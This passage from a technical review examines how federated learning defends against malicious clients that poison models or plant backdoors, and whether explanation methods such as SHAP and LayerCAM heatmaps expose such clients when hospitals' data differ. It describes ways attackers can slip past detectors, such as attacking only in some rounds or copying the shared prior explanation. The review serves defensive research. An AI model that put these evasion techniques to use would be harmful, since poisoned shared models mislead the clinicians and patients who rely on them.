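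A robust aggregation rule can also distort explanations. If it ignores the one hospital where furosemide matters, the shared model will rely less on the drug, and its explanations will look more like the majority's. An operator may take the improved agreement to mean that the rule has removed an attacker.

Centred clipping did well in both experiments, but the right clipping limit depends on how much honest clients differ, which the operator usually doesn't know. Karimireddy and colleagues found that a simple rule for setting the limit worked well in their limited tests.

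They also propose averaging the updates in small random groups, or buckets, before applying a robust rule. With groups of two, the coordinate-wise median's accuracy on skewed data rose from 80% to 96% without attackers and from 64% to 79% with them. However, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that this isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences between updates in every round. If every malicious client lands in a different pair, the share of contaminated inputs to the robust rule also doubles.

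### Ways around the limit

The lower bounds depend on honest clients continuing to disagree at the best shared model. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this needn't happen if the model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest clients' gradients then shrink towards zero during training, so an attacker who keeps trying to disrupt it becomes easier to spot.

Whether this applies to the hospitals depends on what their records contain. If the records show which unit a patient is in, a flexible model can learn that furosemide means something different in a cardiac unit than elsewhere. If they don't, two hospitals may have patients with identical records but different typical outcomes, and no single model can fit both.

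Personalisation is another option. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), clients share most of the model, but each fits its own final part, or "head". Honest clients then agree on how to improve the shared part, apart from errors that shrink with more data and more rounds. This makes that part easier to protect. Explanations of the complete client models may still differ because each has its own head, so an operator would have to examine the shared part separately.

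### Does skew itself conceal attacks?

The second digit experiment is direct evidence that skew can make an attack more harmful. The attackers' updates looked honest in both settings, but they seriously damaged the robust rules only when the data were skewed. However, the experiment measured accuracy, not explanations.

The theory doesn't settle the question for backdoors either, because it concerns the honest clients' average loss, which a backdoor on 0.5% of inputs may barely change. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they study overall accuracy, not backdoors.

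Dou and colleagues tested detectors of malicious clients on data with different amounts of skew, with mixed results. By their definition, a setting of 0.1 means IID data for ten classes and higher values mean more skew, but they later describe 0.1 as extremely uneven. If the definition is right, FLDetector's accuracy against one attack rose from 89% to 100% as the data became more skewed. In a harsher test against a backdoor attack, where each client had only three classes, FLDetector's accuracy fell from 89% on the default split to 72%, but that of another detector, FedREDefense, rose from 75% to 84%.

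Two studies examine explanations under attack, but neither shows that data skew conceals an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues assumed IID data, which they expected to make a malicious client easier to spot. Their clean and poisoned models still had similar explanations, so an attack can leave explanations looking normal even without skew.

The other study, *Accuracy is Not Enough*, found that malicious clients could badly degrade a shared model's heatmaps while leaving most of its predictions unchanged. Its abstract reports accuracy above 96%, but its results table reports the share of predictions that matched those of an unattacked model, which was between 92% and 99%. The unattacked models were between 61% and 92% accurate.

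The main text doesn't compare levels of skew or describe how the researchers divided the data among clients. The heatmap comparison also lacks a baseline for ordinary retraining. With no malicious clients, the similarity score is exactly 1 with no variation, which suggests the researchers compared the clean model with itself.

These two studies therefore do not show whether skew helps an attacker hide from explanations. There is good reason to expect that it does, because honest clients' behaviour varies more under skew. A direct test would repeat the same attack at several values of α, set the limit at each value so that 5% of honest clients exceed it, and count how many malicious clients the explanations expose.

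## Can explanations expose a malicious client when honest clients differ?

Explanations can expose malicious clients even when client data are uneven, and in some experiments they identified every attacker. Those experiments provide much less evidence on how often the methods flag honest clients. The methods also work only if the server can examine each client's model separately.

The best argument for explanation-based defence is that comparing weights is a poor way to compare behaviour. Suppose one network multiplies an input by 2 in its first layer and by 3 in its second, while another multiplies it by 1 and then by 6. Their weights differ, but their predictions are identical. An attacker can also copy an honest model and change only the last layer, so that nearly all the weights match but the predictions are wrong. *SHERPA*, by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, makes both points. An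 explanation depends on what the model does with an input, so the two models' explanations should match in the first case and differ in the second. Explanations also give the operator something to check, such as the class an attacker has targeted.

Harmless differences of this kind are probably rare in FedAvg, because all clients start each round from the same weights. But attackers craft updates that stay close to honest ones, and a backdoor barely affects accuracy, so an operator has good reason to want evidence beyond update similarity and accuracy.

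Sandeepa and colleagues compare SHAP attributions of client models. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use LayerCAM-AE to look for unusual heatmaps (*Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks*, 2025). Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera try to remove attackers without removing honest clients whose data are skewed (*RAB²-DEF*, 2024). Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues track each client's errors and counterfactuals during training (*Federated Behavioural Planes*, 2024).

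| Defence | Data | Clients | Skew | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Digits, clothing, two sets of network traffic | 20, half of them malicious | Not stated | 86–98% | 0–24% |
| LayerCAM-AE | House numbers, CIFAR-100 | 24, three of them malicious | IID and α = 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| RAB²-DEF | Digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 | 100, 500 or one per writer; apparently five malicious per round | Some skewed clients, degree not stated | 84–99% | 0–6% of skewed clients; no figure for the others |
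| Federated Behavioural Planes | Medical tables, digits, CIFAR-10, synthetic data | Six in most plots; 20% malicious in the attack tests | Strong: similar records from two classes per client | Not reported | Not reported |

The RAB²-DEF percentages assume that each round included five malicious and five skewed clients, the largest numbers in its results.

### Looking for contradictory classes

SHERPA works as follows:

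1. The server runs one or more reference inputs through every client model and computes SHAP attributions for every class. With ten digits, each client has ten attribution maps per input.
2. It groups all the maps with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters.
3. Honest clients' maps for the digit 3 should fall into one cluster. If a cluster contains maps for different digits, every client in it gets a point for each of its maps there.
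4. The server excludes clients whose points reach the average and reduces the weight of the others in proportion to their points.

All models get the same reference inputs, so differences in clients' background data can't cause a false alarm.

The method can work even if most clients are malicious, because it detects contradictions rather than minorities. Suppose 16 of 20 clients train on random labels. Their maps look alike and form a single cluster that contains every digit, so each attacker gets ten points and each honest client gets none. The average is 8, and only the attackers score above it. In a test on handwritten digits with 80% of clients malicious, Sandeepa and colleagues caught all the attackers but also flagged 10% of the honest clients.

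The published algorithm can fail to single out attackers when the attack is subtler, however. In one example, three of ten clients swap the labels 1 and 7. A plot of the clusters makes the swap obvious, because the attackers' maps for 7 appear among the honest clients' maps for 1, and vice versa. But every client has one map in each of these two mixed clusters, so all ten get two points. The average is also two, so the rule excludes everybody if it counts ties, as the pseudocode does, and nobody if it doesn't. The detection rates in the table are for attackers with random labels, so they don't cover this case.

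Because SHERPA uses the average score as its limit, it would also exclude at least one client from an entirely honest federation, unless all clients had the same score. Skewed data would probably make this worse. A client with no examples of the digit 7 may produce a meaningless map for it, which HDBSCAN would treat as an outlier. The outliers form a mixed group of their own, so the client could get a point for every digit it lacks. Sandeepa and colleagues don't say how they divided the data among clients, so their results can't show how often this happens.

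Even without known skew, false alarms were common on some datasets. On NSL-KDD, a network traffic dataset, SHERPA caught 98% of attackers but also flagged 24% of honest clients. At those rates, if 5 of 100 clients were malicious, more than four in five flagged clients would be honest.

Detection improves with more reference inputs. In a two-class task on face photographs, the method caught 60% of the attackers when it used one reference photograph, but it also flagged 46% of the honest clients, which is little better than guessing. With five photographs, it caught 100% of the attackers and flagged 9% of the honest clients. On digits, adding a second reference image cut false alarms from 15% to 1% but more than doubled the computation time.

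### Looking for unusual heatmaps

LayerCAM-AE needs no contradiction between classes. The server picks an image from its own test set and computes a heatmap of it for every client model. It uses LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight, while LayerCAM gives every location in the feature map a separate weight:

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j) )

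Here y is the score for the class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at location (i, j), and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

The server then trains an autoencoder on the heatmaps. This is a network that compresses each heatmap into a short code and tries to rebuild the heatmap from it. Because most of the heatmaps come from honest clients, the network should learn to rebuild those well and the attackers' badly. A client becomes suspicious if its reconstruction error exceeds

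δ = mean error + β × standard deviation of the errors

Every three rounds, the server counts how often each client was suspicious and treats a client as malicious if the count is at least two, so one bad heatmap isn't enough.

Zheng and colleagues report perfect detection with both IID and skewed data. At α = 0.1, the three attackers had a reconstruction error of 0.214, while the 21 honest clients had errors of 0.006 or 0.007. This should be the most skewed setting they tested, because a larger α usually means more even data, although the paper describes a larger α as more uneven. They also found that varying α from 0.1 to 0.9 had little effect on the shared model's accuracy, but they don't give detection rates for each value.

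One of their comparisons is the most direct evidence so far that skew can hide an attacker from explanations. They replaced the autoencoder with Krum, which compares the heatmaps by distance, and measured how many attackers Krum caught.

| Attackers caught by comparing heatmaps with Krum | IID | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-50 | 91% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 64% | 34% |
| House numbers, RegNetY | 99.7% | 55% |
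| CIFAR-100, RegNetY | 81% | 95% |

Skew made detection much worse in three of the four cases. The autoencoder still caught every attacker in all of them, so a better comparison can evidently find attackers that a simple one misses.

The choice of heatmap method matters too. With Grad-CAM at α = 0.1, four of the 21 honest clients produced blank heatmaps, and the system mistook those clients for attackers. LayerCAM produced usable heatmaps for the same four. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* also found that Grad-CAM failed at α = 0.1, although in that study the detector itself had nearly stopped working. An operator who uses heatmaps to judge clients should first check that honest clients produce usable ones.

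Honest clients can still look malicious if they have never trained on the class in the server's chosen image. Zheng and colleagues say this is why their system did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It caught 93% of attackers. They report that it flagged 23.8% of honest clients but classified 98.8% of all clients correctly. These figures can't both be true, because the accuracy figure implies a false-alarm rate below 1%. The difference is large enough to matter to an operator, and this was the experiment in which false alarms were most likely.

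The threshold also limits how many clients the system can flag. No more than 1/(1 + β²) of the clients can be β standard deviations above the mean, however the errors are distributed. Zheng and colleagues recommend β between 1 and 2, and at β = 2 the system can never flag more than 20% of clients in a round. If five of 24 clients were malicious and had the errors of 0.214 reported above, they would raise the threshold to 0.218 and all five would escape detection. Zheng and colleagues report detection rates only for experiments with three attackers. For a test with 12 attackers, they report the shared model's accuracy, which was up to eight points lower than with three.

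The opposite problem, flagging honest clients, arises when nobody is attacking. In the experiments, the attackers' huge errors raised the threshold far above any honest client's error. Without attackers, the threshold would depend only on the small differences between honest clients' errors. If those errors followed a bell curve, about 16% of honest clients would exceed the threshold in any round at β = 1, and about 2% at β = 2. The vote would remove flags that come and go, but not flags on a client whose data are always unusual. A false-alarm rate of zero during an attack is therefore poor evidence about false alarms in ordinary operation.

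### Telling skewed clients from attackers

RAB²-DEF directly addresses the problem of honest clients whose features or labels have a skewed distribution. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call these "poor clients" and argue that a detector based on accuracy can't distinguish them from attackers, because both perform badly on the server's test data. However, a model trained on skewed data may still rely on the right part of the image, while a poisoned one may not.

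For each of its validation images, the server approximates every client's model near that image with a linear model, whose weights show how important each pixel is. It then measures how similar clients' weights are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical apart from scale. The server adds up these similarities over all images to give each client an agreement score.

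The server calculates how far each client falls short of the highest score, and excludes clients whose shortfall is more than ln 4 + 1.5 ln 3 (about 3.03) times the average. This cutoff comes from the usual box-plot rule for outliers, assuming shortfalls follow an exponential distribution. Among the remaining clients, those very close to the highest score get twice the weight of the others.

If the assumption were exactly right for a federation of honest clients, 4.8% of them would exceed the limit. The rule also can't remove every attacker in one round if attackers make up more than a third of the clients. Shortfalls can't be negative, so at most a third of the clients can have shortfalls that reach three times the average.

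In the experiments, RAB²-DEF protected skewed clients. The table compares it with DDaBA, an earlier defence that ranks clients by accuracy, and gives ranges across three datasets.

| Average number discarded per round | Malicious, DDaBA | Malicious, RAB²-DEF | Skewed honest, DDaBA | Skewed honest, RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers flip labels | 4.87–4.92 | 4.43–4.95 | 0.93–1.18 | 0.12–0.23 |
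| Attackers send random weights | 4.96 | 4.88–4.96 | 0.25–0.31 | 0–0.03 |
| Attackers plant a backdoor | 3.39–3.83 | 4.18–4.65 | 0.98–1.72 | 0.20–0.31 |

Using explanations to detect backdoor attacks caught more attackers and wrongly flagged fewer honest clients. This is somewhat surprising because the server's validation images don't contain the pattern that triggers the backdoor. Training the backdoor must have also changed the models' explanations of ordinary images. Other attacks, like the one Bhagoji and colleagues studied, may change the explanations less.

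Exclusion harms clients because they have to fall back on their own models. In the backdoor test on CIFAR-10, skewed clients averaged 70% accuracy under DDaBA and 85% under RAB²-DEF. A skewed client that passes the filter may still count only half as much as one with typical explanations.

It's hard to know how far these results generalise, because Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues don't say how skewed the poor clients' data were or how often their method discarded other honest clients. They show explanations of a handwritten 0 from one regular and one poor client, and both roughly follow the digit's outline. A client with no 0s in its training data would be a much harder test.

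Federated Behavioural Planes combines two descriptions of each client. The server needs a small set of trusted records, 250 in most of the experiments. To build the "error plane", it measures a client model's error on each record and compresses these errors into two numbers, which it plots as a point. Two clients with the same accuracy can be far apart on this plot if they get different records wrong.

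The other plot uses counterfactuals, altered records that would change the model's prediction. Similar counterfactuals suggest that two models have similar boundaries between classes. The server generates a set of counterfactuals for each client and measures the distances between the sets.

A client's weight in the shared model is proportional to

(1 − distance from zero error, up to a maximum of 1) × 1/(average distance from other clients' counterfactuals)

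The server averages this score over up to 30 rounds, so that one strange update doesn't ruin an honest client's standing.

Fenoglio and colleagues found that errors alone do not reliably identify attackers when data are skewed, because some honest clients also perform badly throughout. In a test on CIFAR-10, they left one honest client's data out of the server's trusted set. Over 200 rounds, that client's score stayed within the range of the other honest clients' scores and clearly above the attacker's. The test is well suited to the question, but it covers only one such client and an attacker that added random noise.

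The plots can also suggest what an attacker is doing. A client that added noise moved erratically around the shared model, while one that reversed its updates moved in the opposite direction to it. But the client that reversed its updates gained weight late in training, because the shared model was hardly changing and the client's copy resembled it. The attack would also do less damage by then.

Fenoglio and colleagues measure success by the shared model's accuracy. It was up to ten points higher than with the coordinate-wise median when attackers flipped labels, and up to 16 points higher with no attackers. High accuracy suggests that the method discards little useful data, but it doesn't measure how many honest clients received unfairly low weights.

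### Starting from one wrong prediction

An operator can also wait until something goes wrong and then trace the cause. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called FLForensics. It produces an unusual instance-level explanation, which attributes a prediction to clients instead of features.

Suppose the shared model gives a high-risk patient a low risk of kidney injury, and the operator suspects a backdoor. During training, the server has saved the shared model and every client's update at regular intervals. For each saved round, it calculates how much a client's update would have reduced the loss for the wrong answer, "low risk", on this patient's record. Adding up the rounds gives the client's influence score:

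sᵢ = − Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ,ᵢ

Here x is the misclassified record, y is the wrong label, and ℓ is the loss for giving x that label. The shared model's weights in round t are wₜ, the learning rate is ηₜ, and client i's update is gₜ,ᵢ. A positive score means the client pushed the model towards the mistake.

Skew creates an obvious problem here. A hospital where nearly everyone is low-risk will push the model towards "low risk" for all patients, so it will also get a high score. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, sᵢ′, for a different input with the same label. Random values are enough. The honest hospital pushes this input towards "low risk" too, but the attacker has little reason to. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

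| | Score for the misclassified patient | Score for the random input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Honest clients with mostly low-risk patients | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| Other honest clients | −2 | −2 | Not used |

The server clusters the clients by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average score for the misclassified patient is positive. It then flags each remaining cluster whose ratio is no higher than the combined ratio for all the remaining clients. If the top two groups are the same size, the combined ratio is 10/14, or 0.71, so only the malicious group is flagged.

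Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, with three kinds of attack. Most tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics flagged no honest clients in 12 of the 15 tests and at most 3.8% in the others. It caught every attacker in 13 tests and missed at most 12.5% in the other two. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients when it used only the score for the misclassified input, and none when it also used the score for the second input.

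They also varied the skew, on a scale where 0.1 means IID data for ten classes. Detection was perfect at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.7, the method still raised no false alarms but missed 3 of the 20 attackers. This is good evidence that honest and malicious clients can be separated despite skew, at least when the operator has an example of the attack's effect.

That example has to be genuine. At least one cluster always has a ratio no higher than the combined one, so if any client has pushed towards the mistake, the basic rule will usually flag some clients. In one test, where the trigger was a square of only 2 by 2 pixels and the attack almost never worked, FLForensics flagged 10 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers. Jia and colleagues propose that the server first check whether the two scores are similar in every suspicious cluster and, if they are, treat the mistake as an ordinary one.

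Attackers can evade the method to some extent by attacking less often. When each malicious client had a 20% chance of attacking in each round, the server missed 35% of them, but the backdoor worked on only 20% of the chosen inputs. That could still be enough for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once.

### Does the explanation belong to the model?

Even a perfect detector of strange explanations will miss a harmful model if the client can submit an honest-looking explanation with it. SHERPA, LayerCAM-AE and RAB²-DEF avoid this problem because the server computes the explanations from the submitted models. Federated Behavioural Planes is more vulnerable because clients train the network that generates the counterfactuals and send it with the model. The server can check that each counterfactual changes the model's prediction, but an attacker may still be able to choose counterfactuals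 that look ordinary.

Systems in which clients report their own explanations depend entirely on those explanations matching the clients' models. In xFedAlign, one such system, Wasif and colleagues assume that malicious clients can manipulate both their model updates and their explanation summaries. The server receives the summaries only after they have been securely aggregated and noise has been added, so it can't compare any client's explanation with that client's model.

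CHECK, an algorithm developed in Milan and presented in December 2025, tests whether a client's explanation matches its model when the server has both but not the input that the client explained. The server searches for an input that would make the model produce the reported explanation. If the model and explanation match, the search should succeed fairly easily. If the client has paired a poisoned model with a benign explanation, the model should lead the search in the wrong direction.

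The algorithm works with SHAP and plain gradients, and its tests cover three tabular and two image datasets. In all five, the difference between honest and malicious clients was statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.05. Verification in the early rounds was critical.

Malicious and honest clients can differ significantly as groups even when most malicious clients would escape detection individually. Suppose a malicious client looks more suspicious than an honest one in 60% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With 200 clients in each group, the p-value would be about 0.0005. But if both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of honest clients would catch only about 10% of malicious ones. CHECK may do far better, but the public summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the full thesis is under embargo until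 November 2028.

The method could also compromise privacy, because it tries to reconstruct the input behind an explanation. For a hospital, that input could be a patient's record, and the better the method works on honest clients, the more it may reveal about their patients.

### What do explanations add to inspecting updates?

On the skewed data where LayerCAM-AE caught every attacker, Multi-Krum, which measures distances between updates, caught 7% to 10%. But the attackers had kept their models close to the shared model, which is what Multi-Krum checks, and had not tried to imitate honest heatmaps. An attacker who knew about LayerCAM-AE could try to imitate them too. The experiment shows that explanations can reveal an attack designed to evade a distance check, but a fair comparison would also include an attack designed to evade detection by explanations.

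The explanation-based RAB²-DEF and the update-based Robust Learning Rate, which uses only whether clients agree on the direction of each weight's change, both reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 1% on all three datasets. RAB²-DEF had higher ordinary accuracy, at 86% on CIFAR-10 compared with 82%. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues counted discarded skewed clients only for their own method and DDaBA, so their results show that explanations are fairer to these clients than accuracy is, but not that they are fairer than every check on updates.

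FLForensics is the clearest example of how extra information can help. On the same CIFAR-10 data, FLDetector, which looks for updates that are inconsistent between rounds, flagged 54% of the honest clients and missed 85% of the attackers in one test. In another, it misclassified every client, apparently because it separated the two groups perfectly but labeled the wrong one malicious. FLForensics also uses the clients' updates, but it has a known mistake to show what harm to look for.

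This suggests that explanations are most useful as a second check, especially on clients that an update-based detector has already flagged. The two checks' errors aren't fully independent, because an honest client that lacks a class may have both unusual updates and unusual heatmaps. Before excluding a client, the operator should therefore explain several inputs from different classes and check whether the client has data for those classes.

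These methods are incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation because the server needs each client's model or update. Most also need trusted reference data. An operator who has access to both can reasonably use explanations to decide which clients to investigate. However, the published false-alarm rates are too incomplete to justify excluding clients automatically, particularly in a federation where attacks are rare and honest clients differ a lot.

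## Does making explanations agree make the system safer?

A federation can make its clients' explanations agree instead of investigating the clients whose explanations differ. This can protect doctors from a few clients that falsify their explanations. But it doesn't make a harmful model less harmful, and it can remove evidence that an investigator would need.

Two recent systems make explanations agree. iFLASH, by Bonsignori and colleagues, combines clients' explanations of a finished model, while xFedAlign, by Wasif and colleagues, makes clients' explanations more similar during training.

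### iFLASH: averaging the better explanations

When a user asks about a prediction, iFLASH works as follows:

1. The user sends the input, such as a patient's record, to the server, which runs the shared model on it.
2. The server sends the input to every client.
3. Each client computes SHAP values for the shared model's prediction, with 32 to 40 of its own records as the background.
4. The client scores its explanation for faithfulness and sends the explanation and the score to the server. It also reports how accurate the shared model is on its own data.
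5. The server combines the explanations into one.

To calculate the faithfulness score, the client replaces one feature at a time with its own average value for that feature. It records pᵢ, the probability that the model still gives to its original prediction after losing feature i. The score is

faithfulness = −corr(φ, p)

where φ holds the attributions. The score is close to 1 if replacing the features with the largest attributions hurts the prediction most, and negative if replacing them hurts it least.

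Bonsignori and colleagues compare eight rules for combining the explanations. Some use the F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, while macro F1 weights all classes equally.

| Clients included | Weight of each client |
|---|---|
| All | Equal |
| All | Weighted F1 |
| All | Macro F1 |
| All | Faithfulness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
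| Those with positive faithfulness | Equal |
| Those with positive faithfulness | Faithfulness (if nobody qualifies, all clients by macro F1) |
| Those with positive faithfulness | Macro F1 |
| The most faithful quarter | Equal |

The last rule did best overall. The paper describes it as the top 25%, but its formula keeps every client at or above the "first quartile", which usually means the top 75%. With 12 or 16 clients, it beat the plain average in all 18 combinations of dataset, skew and number of clients, by 0.01 to 0.14. With 50 to 150 clients, the two rules differed by at most 0.02, because errors in individual explanations cancel out in a large average. The most uneven artificial split used α = 0.99, so its skew was probably much milder than in the xFedAlign experiments, which used α = 0.1.

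Part of this gain is built in, because the rule selects explanations by the same measure the researchers use to judge the result. The scores were also low in absolute terms. On a dataset of seven types of dried bean, every rule's average faithfulness was negative, from −0.30 to −0.15. The combined explanation broadly agreed with one computed from the pooled data, but the pooled explanation also scored below zero.

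The choice of background often mattered more than the rule. SHAP-FL, a rival method, takes a plain average but has each client build its background differently. On census data, it scored between 0.41 and 0.65, while iFLASH's best rule scored below 0.22 in five of six settings. On diamond data, SHAP-FL's scores ranged from −0.65 to 0.48, so its background isn't reliably better.

A malicious client could easily exploit iFLASH, because clients score their own explanations. With 12 clients, the final explanation combines those of the top-scoring three. A client that reports a perfect score would supply a third of the final explanation, compared with a twelfth under a plain average, and three such clients could determine all of it. The server could prevent this by computing the scores itself. It already has the model, the input and the explanations, so it would need only a common set of average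 feature values. Bonsignori and colleagues leave malicious clients to future work.

iFLASH also can't reveal a client that has trained a harmful model, because all clients explain the shared model. It does have one advantage for unusual hospitals, though. A cardiac hospital whose explanation is the most faithful for a cardiac patient would count for more, even if every other hospital disagrees.

### One round of xFedAlign

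In xFedAlign, the explanations come from the surrogates that clients train to imitate their models. In the digit experiments, each surrogate is a small linear network with about 10,000 parameters. A round goes like this:

1. The server sends out the shared model and a "prior", which holds one reference explanation for each class.
2. Each client trains its copy of the model on its own data, as in FedAvg.
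3. In every second round, the client also trains its surrogate to reproduce the client model's predictions.
4. The client computes attributions from the surrogate and condenses them into one average explanation per class, without signs, as for EDI.
5. It keeps the largest values, 128 of 784 pixels in the digit experiments, and adds random noise for privacy. The resulting summary takes about 3 kilobytes.
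6. It adjusts the surrogate to bring its explanations closer to the prior.
7. The server averages the client models with FedAvg. For each pixel and class, it takes the median of the clients' summaries, and it rescales the result into the next prior.

The paper writes each client's objective as a sum of three terms:

L = L_task(θ) + a · L_sur(g; θ) + β Σ_c JSD(E_c, Π_c)

Here θ is the client model and g is the surrogate. L_task is the ordinary training loss, and L_sur measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from the client model's. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the surrogate's explanation E_c for class c and the prior Π_c. The weights are a and β, and β rises from 0 to 0.2 over the first six of 15 rounds.

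### How much agreement does it produce?

Wasif and colleagues tested xFedAlign with eight clients and five runs per setting. The table gives their results at α = 0.1, with drift measured by EDI. "Unshared" means that clients explain their models independently.

| Dataset | Drift, unshared | Drift, xFedAlign | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.110 | 0.076 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
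| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.263 | 0.166 | 70.7% | 71.0% |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.043 | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| Census income | 0.059 | 0.004 | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| German credit | 0.072 | 0.012 | 31.5% | 72.5% |
| Alzheimer's brain scans | 0.048 | 0.002 | 46.4% | 77.9% |
| Card fraud | 0.001 | 0.002 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Drift fell clearly on six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and on card fraud, xFedAlign's drift was slightly higher. On news articles, unshared drift was lower under skew than with IID data, so the improvement there probably didn't come from repairing damage caused by skew. EDI also uses a different reference for each system, which makes all these comparisons less certain.

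xFedAlign is supposed to leave the main model unchanged, so its accuracy should match FedAvg's apart from random variation. The two match on five datasets, but xFedAlign's accuracy is 15 points higher on film reviews, 32 on brain scans and 41 on German credit. FedAvg's 31.5% on German credit is worse than random guessing between the two classes. Something other than the explanations must have differed between these runs, so the drift scores for these three datasets may come from quite different models.

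The best test of the alignment term is to remove it and leave everything else unchanged. On the digits, this raised drift only from 0.084 to 0.093. The paper calls the term the primary driver of consistency, although the privacy noise had a much larger effect.

It isn't clear why noise should make clients agree. Wasif and colleagues suggest that it smooths out individual clients' quirks before the server takes the median. But a client's shares add up to one, so the 128 values it keeps average at most 0.008, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A median over eight clients would reduce that only to about 0.04, so the prior would be mostly noise. xFedAlign reached almost zero drift on IID digits, which it could not have done with such a prior. The experiments therefore probably used a different scale from the one in the published formulas.

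The paper also offers a proof that drift shrinks from round to round, up to a small residual. The proof assumes that the combined explanation never moves further than the clients' explanations move on average. This holds for a plain average but not for a median, although the paper says it holds for both. If three clients give furosemide shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, and the middle one changes to 60%, the median moves by 10 points while the clients move by 3.3 points on average.

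### Agreement without a change in the model

The alignment term contains the surrogate and the prior, but not the client model, so its gradient changes only the surrogate. Wasif and colleagues present this as an advantage, because alignment then can't reduce accuracy. For the same reason, alignment can't correct a client model that relies on the wrong evidence.

Suppose client A's model gives furosemide 60% of the attribution, client B's gives it 40%, and the prior says 50%. The imitation term pulls each surrogate towards its own client model, and the alignment term pulls it towards the prior. If the two pulls are equally strong, the surrogates settle at 55% and 45%. The reported gap is then 10 points, although the client models still differ by 20.

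A surrogate can sometimes move to the prior and still imitate its model just as well. Suppose every patient in a hospital's cardiac unit receives furosemide and nobody else does. A surrogate can then reproduce the client model's predictions equally well from the drug or from the unit, and the alignment term determines which one it uses. The explanation may therefore name the unit even though the model uses the drug.

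The paper proves that a surrogate will be accurate if its model family includes one that perfectly imitates the main model. Linear surrogates are unlikely to meet that condition for an image classifier. In the same experiments, a linear model reached only 90% accuracy on IID digits, compared with 99% for the main network.

xFedAlign's explanations did contain real information about the model. On skewed digits, their insertion score was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for unshared explanations. But switching off alignment hardly changed the insertion score, so the gain must come from another part of the system. Wasif and colleagues themselves caution that alignment doesn't guarantee fairness or causal faithfulness.

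### Protection against false explanations

Taking the median does limit how far a few malicious clients can shift the combined explanation. Suppose eight hospitals explain the same test patient's risk, and their attributions for furosemide are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 14 points. The average is 3.6 and the median is 2. If the last hospital is malicious and reports 1,000 instead of 14, the average rises to 127, but the median stays at 2.

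Wasif and colleagues tested this protection only on the handwritten digits, in the experiment where malicious clients exaggerate chosen pixels. With skewed data, 16% of the 128 most important pixels changed for xFedAlign and 23% for unshared explanations. These seem to be averages over several attack strengths, including no attack at all. The results for each strength are more useful:

| Malicious clients | Top pixels changed, unshared | Top pixels changed, xFedAlign |
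|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 128 | 0 |
| 20% | 49 | 2 |
| 30% | 49 | 27 |
| 40% | 49 | 49 |

The protection is excellent when 20% of clients are malicious but gone at 40%, even though malicious clients are still a minority. A median weakens before attackers make up half the clients because they shift which honest value is in the middle. For example, if three of eight clients report huge values, the median becomes the average of the two highest honest values.

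From 20% upwards, all four rival systems gave the same figure of 49, including the one whose clients share no explanations. This suggests that the test averaged the clients' explanations in each of those systems. If so, it mostly compares a median with an average, and a federation could get the benefit of a median without pulling any client's explanations towards a prior.

The test also covers only attacks on explanations. xFedAlign still combines the client models with FedAvg, so a backdoor enters the shared model as easily as it would without xFedAlign. The attacker also receives the prior every round and can submit a copy of it as its own explanation, which would look ordinary.

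### Can the server compute a median at all?

xFedAlign's privacy guarantee assumes that secure aggregation hides each client's summary and reveals only a total or average. Its published algorithm then takes the median of the individual summaries. These two steps are incompatible, because a sum doesn't determine a median. The values 1, 2 and 9 have the same sum as 3, 4 and 5, but the medians are 2 and 4.

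If the server sees the individual summaries, it can compute the median, but the privacy guarantee no longer holds as stated. If it sees only the sum, it can compute only an average, which a single dishonest client can distort. The robustness results therefore don't apply to a system with ordinary secure aggregation.

The conflict is well known. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* noted in 2019 that secure aggregation was designed for sums, and that it was unclear which robust rules could work with it. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) advises anyone designing a defence to state what kind of system it requires.

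Some methods get around the problem, but they have drawbacks. *Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) has the server take a median across groups of clients, seeing only the sum of each group's updates. One malicious client can then corrupt its whole group's sum, and the rest of the group dilutes an unusual honest client's update.

*Giskard* (2026) finds a median by counting. The server asks whether each client's value is at most some number, every client answers 1 or 0, and a secure protocol reveals only the total, with some noise. In the example with eight hospitals, ignoring the noise, the search could go like this:

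| Question | Hospitals answering yes |
|---|---|
| At most 8 points? | 7 |
| At most 4? | 7 |
| At most 2? | 5 |
| At most 1? | 1 |

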